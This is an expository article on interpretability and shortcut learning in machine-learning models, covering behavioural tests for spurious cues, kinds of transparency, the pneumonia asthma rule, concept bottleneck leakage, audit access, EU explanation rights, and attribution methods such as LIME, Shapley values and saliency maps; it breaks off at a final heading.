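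Accuracy could also have fallen because the edits made the questions harder overall. To check, the researchers looked at which options the models chose. After an edit lengthened a wrong option, models chose it 9.47 points more often and chose the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the question had simply become harder, the extra errors should have been spread over all the wrong options. In a separate test, models saw only the options. When the researchers shortened the right option and left the others unchanged, models chose it 6.79 points less often. These results suggest that length was a cause, though the researchers accept that the new wording may also have made some wrong options more believable.

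Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions, 50 for each cue. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. They rated the cue problem as improved in 91 and partly improved in 57. So even edits that pass the automatic checks often leave some of the cue in place, and the measured drops may understate how much some models rely on it.

### Cues that nobody has proposed

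A person or program has to propose a cue before any of these tests can check for it. *MedQA-MM* filtered out or repaired questions with known shortcuts to assemble a set of 1,000, which it calls "shortcut-mitigated" because other cues may remain. Models scored 5.21% on these questions from the text alone, while guessing would score at least 20%. The score is probably that far below chance because the selection favoured questions these models had failed without the image. It is therefore weak evidence that a new model would find no useful cues in the text.

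An automatic search extends the list of candidates but can still miss shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava's program tests only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. They also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In one of its six parts, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks. They point out that either that part had no surface cues or it had cues the code couldn't express.

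Suppose one classifier identifies horses by their shape, and another does the same except that it always answers "horse" when the picture has a copyright tag. A reviewer could swap the backgrounds, repaint the textures and rotate the animals in thousands of pictures without finding any difference between the two classifiers, unless some of the pictures had a tag.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*. Many different rules fit the training data and the available tests, so these can't determine which rule the model has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same data by the same procedure, changing only details such as the random starting values. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently under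 new conditions. These were 2020 systems, but the logical problem doesn't depend on the type of model.

More testing reduces the problem but can't remove it. With just 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A reviewer who tests 100,000 of them leaves 948,576 untested, and a rule that matches every observed answer could still give any answer on the rest. In practice, we assume that a model that behaves sensibly on the tested inputs will do the same on similar ones, which is often reasonable. But this depends on knowing which inputs the model treats as similar, and people may judge similarity by different features.

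### When behavioural evidence is enough

Behavioural tests alone can show that a model uses a particular cue. If removing a copyright tag, and nothing else, changes a classifier's answer from "horse" to "car", the answer depended on the tag. No information about the classifier's internals could overturn that result. A reviewer who would reject any model that relies on such a cue needs no further evidence.

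Behavioural tests can also put an upper limit on how often a known cue changes the answer. Suppose a reviewer removes the tag from 300 randomly chosen pictures and the answer never changes. If removing it changed the answer in 1% of such pictures, 300 in a row without a change would occur only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided that future pictures come from the same source as those tested. This may be enough for a low-risk use, particularly if conditions are stable, as with a camera fixed above a conveyor belt. If the developer retrains the model, the reviewer has to repeat the test, because the new version may have learned a different rule.

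A reviewer needs more than behavioural tests when the decision depends on the model having no important shortcuts beyond those tested, when the model will meet conditions the tests don't cover, or when nobody can make the edit to the input that a test requires. *MedQA-MM* identified nine questions in which an implant, tube or other trace of treatment gave the answer away. It recommends excluding such questions, because erasing the device could change the medical content of the image. A hospital can't exclude patients who have implants, so it would have to find another way to check whether a model relies on the implants.

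In these cases, a reviewer may have to examine the training data or the model itself, which requires more access than submitting inputs. The reviewer can then test any findings by changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The researchers then erased the tag from those photographs and pasted it onto a picture of a car, which confirmed that the classifier used it.

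## Which kinds of transparency bear on a model's grounds?

Developers may call a model transparent because they published its code, because they documented its training data, or because the model is small enough to read. A reviewer who wants to know whether a cow classifier uses grass will learn something different from each, and may learn nothing useful. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that a claim of interpretability means little until the person making it says which kind they mean, and he distinguished kinds that other researchers had conflated.

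### What people mean by a transparent model

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters (its internal numbers) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but they calculate so slowly that this makes little difference for large models. ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion multiplications for one image, which would take a person about 127 years at one per second. Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of features may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

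A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that people can grasp. In a linear model, each weight shows how strongly one feature counts towards the prediction. Lipton warns that such weights are easy to misread because they depend on which other features the model has. His example is flu vaccination, illustrated here with invented numbers. Of 1,000 old people, 800 are vaccinated and 10% of them catch flu, compared with 20% of the other 200. Of 1,000 young people, 200 are vaccinated and 2% of them catch flu, compared with 4% of the other 800. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, yet 8.4% of all vaccinated people catch flu and only 7.2% of the rest, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age will therefore give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, while a model with age will give it a weight that lowers it. Both weights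 accurately describe how the model uses vaccination, but neither is evidence about the vaccine unless we know which other features the model has.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a single best solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. The best solution for the cow photographs may still include a large weight on grass, so the proof doesn't help our reviewer.

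Lipton contrasts all three with explanations added afterwards, such as a sentence of reasons, a highlighted image or a list of similar cases. These may be informative without describing how the model works, and a developer who optimises them to satisfy users may produce plausible but misleading ones. People explain their own decisions only in this way, since nobody can step through the calculations in another person's brain.

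Later papers have kept the three kinds of transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) claims that the kinds are nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. This is true only if simulating a model includes understanding its inputs. Anyone can follow the rule "answer yes if feature 17 exceeds 0.3", but if nobody knows what feature 17 measures, nobody can tell from the rule what grounds the answer rests on.

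In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run* transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including its data and hardware. A person can have any of them without the others. Cosmologists knew which calculation they wanted from two standard software packages, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Correct code can also give a wrong result on a particular run, for example when cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope.

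Machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that trains the model and the one the model learns. Creel notes that we may understand the training algorithm well, and even trace how every artificial neuron responds to an image, without knowing how much each neuron contributed to the answer. Knowing a model's grounds amounts to functional transparency of the learned algorithm.

| Kind of transparency | What the reviewer knows | What the reviewer learns about the features used |
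|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Every step from input to prediction | All of them and how they combine, provided the inputs have a clear meaning |
| Decomposability | The meaning of each input and parameter | The role of each part, though a large model may have too many parts to put together |
| Algorithmic transparency | How training works | Nothing about what this model learned |
| Explanation added afterwards | An account of a prediction or a model | Features worth testing, until someone has checked that the account is faithful |
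| Functional transparency | The algorithm | All of them if it is the learned algorithm, none if it is only the training algorithm |
| Structural transparency | How the code carries out the algorithm | Which data reach the model and in what form, but not which of them a neural network responds to |
| Run transparency | The data, hardware and execution of one run | What the model received on that occasion, such as a mark added by a scanner, but not whether the mark affected the prediction |

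### Why code, data and documentation are not enough

The code for an image classifier mostly specifies the layout of the network, the loss and the method for adjusting the weights. The same code will produce a cow classifier from one set of pictures and a pneumonia classifier from another, and it contains no line about grass or hospital tokens. Creel's example is scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest members of one race more often for the same crimes, arrest records will bias the scores. A reviewer can't find this bias by reading the code and has to know how the data was collected.

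Training data are therefore more informative than code, but they only narrow down the grounds a model might use. Several features may predict the labels equally well, as in the pictures of stars and moons, and two models trained on the same data with the same code can still learn different rules.

A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results. The invented grass classifier and shape classifier have the same purpose, training data and accuracy, so an honest developer could publish the same card for both. Reporting accuracy separately for cows on sand would distinguish them, but the developer would first have to suspect that the background mattered.

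Published weights determine every prediction a model will make. For a small linear model, they may be enough to show whether those predictions rest on human-like grounds. ResNet-50's weights are about 25 million unlabelled numbers, which a reviewer can use only with further methods for analysing the model's internals.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large project from the mid-1990s that compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) A third method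 produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

The rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. But the hospitals wanted to use the prediction to decide who needed care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. The records contain only the 5%. A model that learns this figure fits the data correctly, but a hospital that relies on it to send asthmatic patients home will raise their risk of death to 20%.

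Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule would have made predictions about them more accurate. A list of the model's most important features might not have helped either, because a doctor would also take asthma into account, but as a sign of higher risk, whereas the model treated it as a sign of lower risk.

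The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have repaired the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

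Caruana and colleagues say that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule too, but they report no test of this. A researcher could easily have tested it by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each patient's record and running the network again. The idea of testing asthma at all came from the readable rules, because the researchers could read through everything the rule-based model had learned.

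Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and trained a *generalised additive model with pairwise interactions*. It has the form

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and g converts the probability to a scale on which scores can be added. Each fⱼ gives a score for one feature and can be a curve of any shape, so a reviewer can read it from a graph. Each fᵢⱼ gives a score for a pair of features and appears as a coloured grid. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. The score for age, for example, ran from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those of 85 and over. If the scale is the logarithm of the odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, this difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by e⁰·⁶, or about 1.8, leaving the pairs aside.

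The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than those of logistic regression (0.843) and two less readable methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). It had again learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and the researchers pointed out that an expert could delete or redraw the asthma graph. The graphs also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but said this needed investigation, because a graph can't show whether a pattern comes from the disease or from the treatment. Deleting the asthma graph also doesn't guarantee a repair, because wheezing is a separate feature and may carry some of the same information.

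Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a general conclusion from cases like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). When a decision has serious consequences, she argues, developers should build a model that people can read instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

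She also argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would itself be a readable model with the same behaviour, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Even an explanation that gives nearly the same answers as the model may name the wrong features. The invented shape classifier agrees with the grass classifier on about 905 of the 1,000 test images, so someone could offer it as a 90% accurate explanation of the grass classifier, although the two use none of the same features.

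Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When many rules fit the data about equally well, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple enough for people to read, and a developer can choose that one. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. Anyone who reads the list can see that it uses sex and can argue about whether it should.

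The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, as do the results of a second task in the same paper, in which Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model's AUC was 0.7833 and the best opaque model's was 0.7835. But the inputs in both tasks were named medical facts, and Rudin makes her claim mainly for data of this kind. A pixel has no meaning by itself, and no current large language model is small enough for a person to read. Lipton adds that doctors who insist on a transparent model may give up accuracy, and with it better care. The developer has to try both kinds of model on the task to find out how much accuracy they would give up.

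### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to give image classifiers the named inputs they lack. They split a network into two stages. The first turns an image x into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and the second makes its prediction from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The concepts included bone spurs for knee X-rays and wing colour for photographs of birds. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor who noticed that the first stage had missed a bone spur could correct the score and get a new prediction. When the researchers changed the backgrounds of the bird photographs, the concept models made fewer errors than an ordinary network, so the design may reduce reliance on the background as well as making the model easier to read.

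However, the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called *leakage*. For example, a model might have to tell cows from horses using one concept, "has four legs". In the training pictures, the cows stand on grass and the horses on sand. The concept is true of every animal, so it should be useless. But the score is a probability, and the first stage can output 0.99 when it detects grass and 0.98 when it detects sand. The second stage can then learn to predict "cow" when the score is 0.99.

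Training may encourage a model to encode other information in its concept scores. If developers train the concept and prediction stages together, they minimise the sum of the two losses. Suppose every animal in the images has four legs. With the loss −ln *p*, scoring them all 0.99 for "has four legs" gives an average concept loss of 0.010 per image. Scoring half of them 0.99 and half 0.98, depending on whether the image contains grass, raises that only to 0.015. But the prediction stage can then use the difference, and its loss can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to nearly zero. A reviewer would see "has four legs: yes" beside every answer, even though the answers depended on grass.

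Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that concept scores encoded information beyond the concepts, and that the natural remedies didn't fully prevent this leakage. One remedy is to round every score to yes or no, which would stop the leak in the cow example. But the first stage's score for "has horns" may still be based on grass, and rounding doesn't fix that. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used attribution methods in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and concluded that the concepts in the models they examined didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A reviewer should therefore treat a concept's name as a hypothesis and test it by swapping the background, which should leave both the concept scores and the answer unchanged.

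### Do people benefit from seeing the model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a visible, simple model helps the people who use it. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some had a model with two features and others a model with eight. Some saw the formula and others only the predictions. The two-feature formula was

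price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately (p < 0.001), by roughly 0.9 standard deviations if we convert the reported test statistic. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, so making a formula visible doesn't necessarily make it easy to simulate. Seeing the two-feature formula also didn't lead people to rely on the model more. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average if they had adopted the model's predictions unchanged, but those who saw the two-feature formula deviated from them about as much as those who had the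 eight-feature black box (p = 0.5).

The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, of which the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000. Anyone who can see the formula can work out why the price is too high. Yet participants who saw a formula corrected the price less than those who didn't:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing a formula on the correction |
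|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Smaller correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Smaller correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

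In the fourth experiment, the effect without a warning was about 0.37 standard deviations by the same conversion. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who had just worked out that the model would predict $1.5 million may have stuck to that number, or the formula may have distracted them from the apartment itself. The effect persisted when nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so sticking to a guess can't be the whole explanation. It disappeared when a message drew attention to the odd layout, which is consistent with the distraction explanation.

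The participants were lay people using one linear model, and doctors or auditors might do better. The study also measured the prices they settled on, not whether they knew which features the model used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that they thought of the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the large weight on bathrooms, and that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. The visible formula helped the researchers look for the model's weaknesses in advance, as an auditor would, but it hindered participants, who judged apartments one at a time.

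### What auditors can get access to

An outside auditor can examine only what the developer makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts this access into levels. With *black-box* access, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs, and so can swap backgrounds and count how many answers change. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer. The auditor can then see whether removing the grass lowered the probability of "cow" even when the answer stayed the same. *White-box* access gives the auditor the weights, the activations and the ability to retrain the model. Many attribution methods and most analyses of internals require this level of access.

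They also describe *outside-the-box* access, which covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. It can't be ranked above or below the other kinds of access. An auditor who had all the horse classifier's weights might never think to check for copyright tags. Looking through the training photographs might reveal the tags within an hour, but the auditor would still need to run the classifier to find out whether it used them.

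Developers have reasons to refuse white-box access, since weights are valuable and easy to copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through a controlled interface or at a secure site, so that the weights never leave the developer. How much an auditor gains from this depends on the model. White-box access to the pneumonia model provides 56 graphs that a doctor can read in an afternoon, while access to a large neural network only lets the auditor start an investigation.

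### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. When a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this right currently applies. According to SRD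 Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, another law firm's guide, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

The General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment on what it requires (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the assessment used and how. The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a plausible account of creditworthiness would not be enough if the system had used something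 else. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough either. The court suggests telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which describes the effect of an intervention in the sense used here. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

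## Do highlighted input features show what a model used?

An attribution gives each part of an input a score intended to measure how much that part contributed to the prediction. The scores are usually shown as a saliency map for an image and as coloured words for a text. Attributions can be calculated even for models whose internal workings nobody can interpret. There are several ways to calculate them, so to interpret the scores a reviewer needs to know what the calculation changed in the input, what it held fixed, and what it used as a *baseline*, the content that stands in for a missing feature.

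### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. For an image, it has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of regions greyed out, and run the model on them.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
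4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which regions are visible.

The last step minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and f(z) is the probability the model gives to the label. The list z′ records each region as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is grey. A region's attribution is its coefficient in the linear formula g. LIME also limits how many regions can have a coefficient, so that people can understand the result.

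Suppose a picture has two regions, an animal and grass, and a model gives these probabilities for "cow" (the numbers are invented):

| Visible regions | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|
| Animal and grass | 0.9 |
| Animal only | 0.7 |
| Grass only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

If all four copies count equally, the best formula is 0.15 + 0.5 × animal + 0.3 × grass, which misses each probability by 0.05. The copy with neither region looks very unlike the original. If it counts for almost nothing, the animal's score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the grass's from 0.3 to 0.2. Only a setting of the explanation method has changed; the model is the same.

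Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten features per review, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. For images, LIME greys out fixed regions to see which ones affect the prediction. The researchers point out that this can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole picture and remains when one region is greyed out.

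The baseline also affects the scores. Sokol and Flach (2020) describe in *LIMEtree* a common version of LIME that fills each hidden region with its own average colour instead of grey. They applied it to a photograph that Inception v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they hid everything except the highest-scoring region, the probability was still 77%. When they filled the hidden regions with black instead, the probability was 9% and the network's top prediction became "Siberian husky". Average colours leave the edges between regions visible, which may be enough for the network to recognise the animal. Switching to black also reversed the order of the two highest-scoring regions.

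### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the values named after him in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In an attribution, the members are the features and the winnings are the model's output. The method adds the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

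n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when the features in the set S are present and the rest are at the baseline. The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. In the cow picture, adding the animal first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, and adding it after the grass raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The animal's Shapley value is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5. The grass adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from the baseline to the full picture. They match the equally weighted LIME scores, but with more than two features the two methods generally differ.

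Shapley values don't show how a model combines features, so two models can have identical values for a picture even though their predictions rest on different grounds. For example, one rule might answer "cow" if a picture contains a cow shape or grass, while another requires both. For a cow on grass, each feature gets a value of 0.5 under either rule. But for a cow on a beach, only the first rule answers "cow".

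The choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) points to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law that requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A lender might score applicants by their income minus twice their debts, in thousands of dollars, and reject one with an income of 30 and debts of 10. If the baseline is the average applicant, with an income of 35 and debts of 5, income contributes −5 and debts −10, so debt is the main reason. If it is the average *successful* applicant, with an income of 50 and debts of 8, income contributes −20 and debts −4, so an equally correct calculation makes income the main reason.

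### Gradient maps

LIME and Shapley values require many runs of a model. A gradient map requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it also requires access to the weights. For each pixel xᵢ, it computes ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay the same. Since this method doesn't remove any pixels, it doesn't need a baseline to replace them with.

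A slight change to an important feature can have little effect on a model's output. Classifiers commonly convert a score into a probability p along a curve whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradient of the probability is almost zero when the model is most confident. Using the gradient of the score avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with the rule that accepts either a cow shape or grass, because a slight change to the cow makes no difference while the grass is there.

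Other methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Integrated gradients uses a baseline image b, often plain black, and fades from it to the real image:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average gradient along the way.

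With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, and so is the pixel's attribution. The black patches of a cow therefore get zero attribution, even if the model relies on them.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on whether attributions help people notice when a model relies on a shortcut. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

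Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the model's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered a set of questions, then answered them again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
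| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the 60 extra photographs show that the students were right about the snow. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and 12 students had already thought of snow, presumably because of the two mistakes. Sokol and Flach doubt that snow mattered in one of the husky pictures, since the average colour of a snowy region still looks like snow. However, they examined the labels of Inception v3, so their doubt doesn't affect the husky classifier's results on the 60 photographs.

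In a second experiment, a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on websites about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69%). People recruited online, who weren't experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better version when they saw explanations for both. Their task was easier than a reviewer's usually is, because they had two classifiers to compare and because the highlighted words were themselves the features.

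### Sorting thousands of maps

A reviewer has time to look at only a few maps. If 1% of the images contain a copyright tag, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the tag that the horse classifier used, therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps automatically.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain how it works. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received inputs of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. SpRAy then measures how similar each pair of maps is, for example by

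s = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. From these similarities it calculates a few coordinates for each image, so that images with similar maps lie close together on a chart. Horses with a copyright tag would form a cluster, because their maps all highlight the same corner. A reviewer who opened a few of those images would see the tag without having suspected it.

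Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in April 2026 on ResNet-18 networks, a small type of image classifier. They used five datasets, most in two versions, making nine in total. Each had a known shortcut that predicted the label, such as background brightness in synthetic pictures of squares or watermark opacity in photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. The groups of training images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label were the smallest, and in all but one dataset they had only eight images each.

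SpRAy did find cues that the researchers hadn't planned. In a cancer dataset, it grouped a few tissue images that had a black bar across them, all from one class. In photographs labelled by hair colour, it often grouped people by the colour of the background. The researchers didn't test whether the networks relied on either cue.

The method was less successful with the shortcuts the researchers already knew about. It separated the squares almost perfectly, but in the smiling dataset only 20% of the images it placed in one small group belonged there. In four of the nine versions, they couldn't get usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on the charts, trying many settings until the groups looked right. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

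### Maps that don't depend on what the model learned

If a map of highlighted features reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks, including Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. Plain gradient maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random, even though the network could no longer classify anything. They still showed a crisp outline of the object, much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't depend on the model. Failing this test is a good reason not to use a method's maps as evidence of a model's grounds, though passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful.

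### Shortcuts that the reviewer doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50 on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

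They confirmed which networks used the cue by an intervention. They added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. Then they compared the networks' maps on a scale where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar. These are the results for the hospital tag on X-rays of hands:

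| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it (first row), but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it (second row). For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps from the normal network resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than those from the spurious network (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every row, as one would expect from a method that mostly traces edges, because a printed tag has sharp edges.

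The third row concerns a reviewer who sees only untagged images. The two networks' maps were only weakly similar, except with guided backpropagation, but in practice a reviewer has one network and no sound copy to compare it with. A map of an untagged image also can't highlight the tag. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the blur was present and the researchers knew about it.

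Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among those who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the spurious classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Adding a warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating. The only group to reject the spurious classifier, with a median of 2, had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a named concept affects the answer. TCAV can only test named concepts, so it doesn't help with a shortcut nobody suspects.

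The husky experiment was more favourable to explanations, possibly because of its design. The students saw two revealing mistakes, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Snow also fills much of a picture, and people can recognise it without expertise.

### Maps that look right

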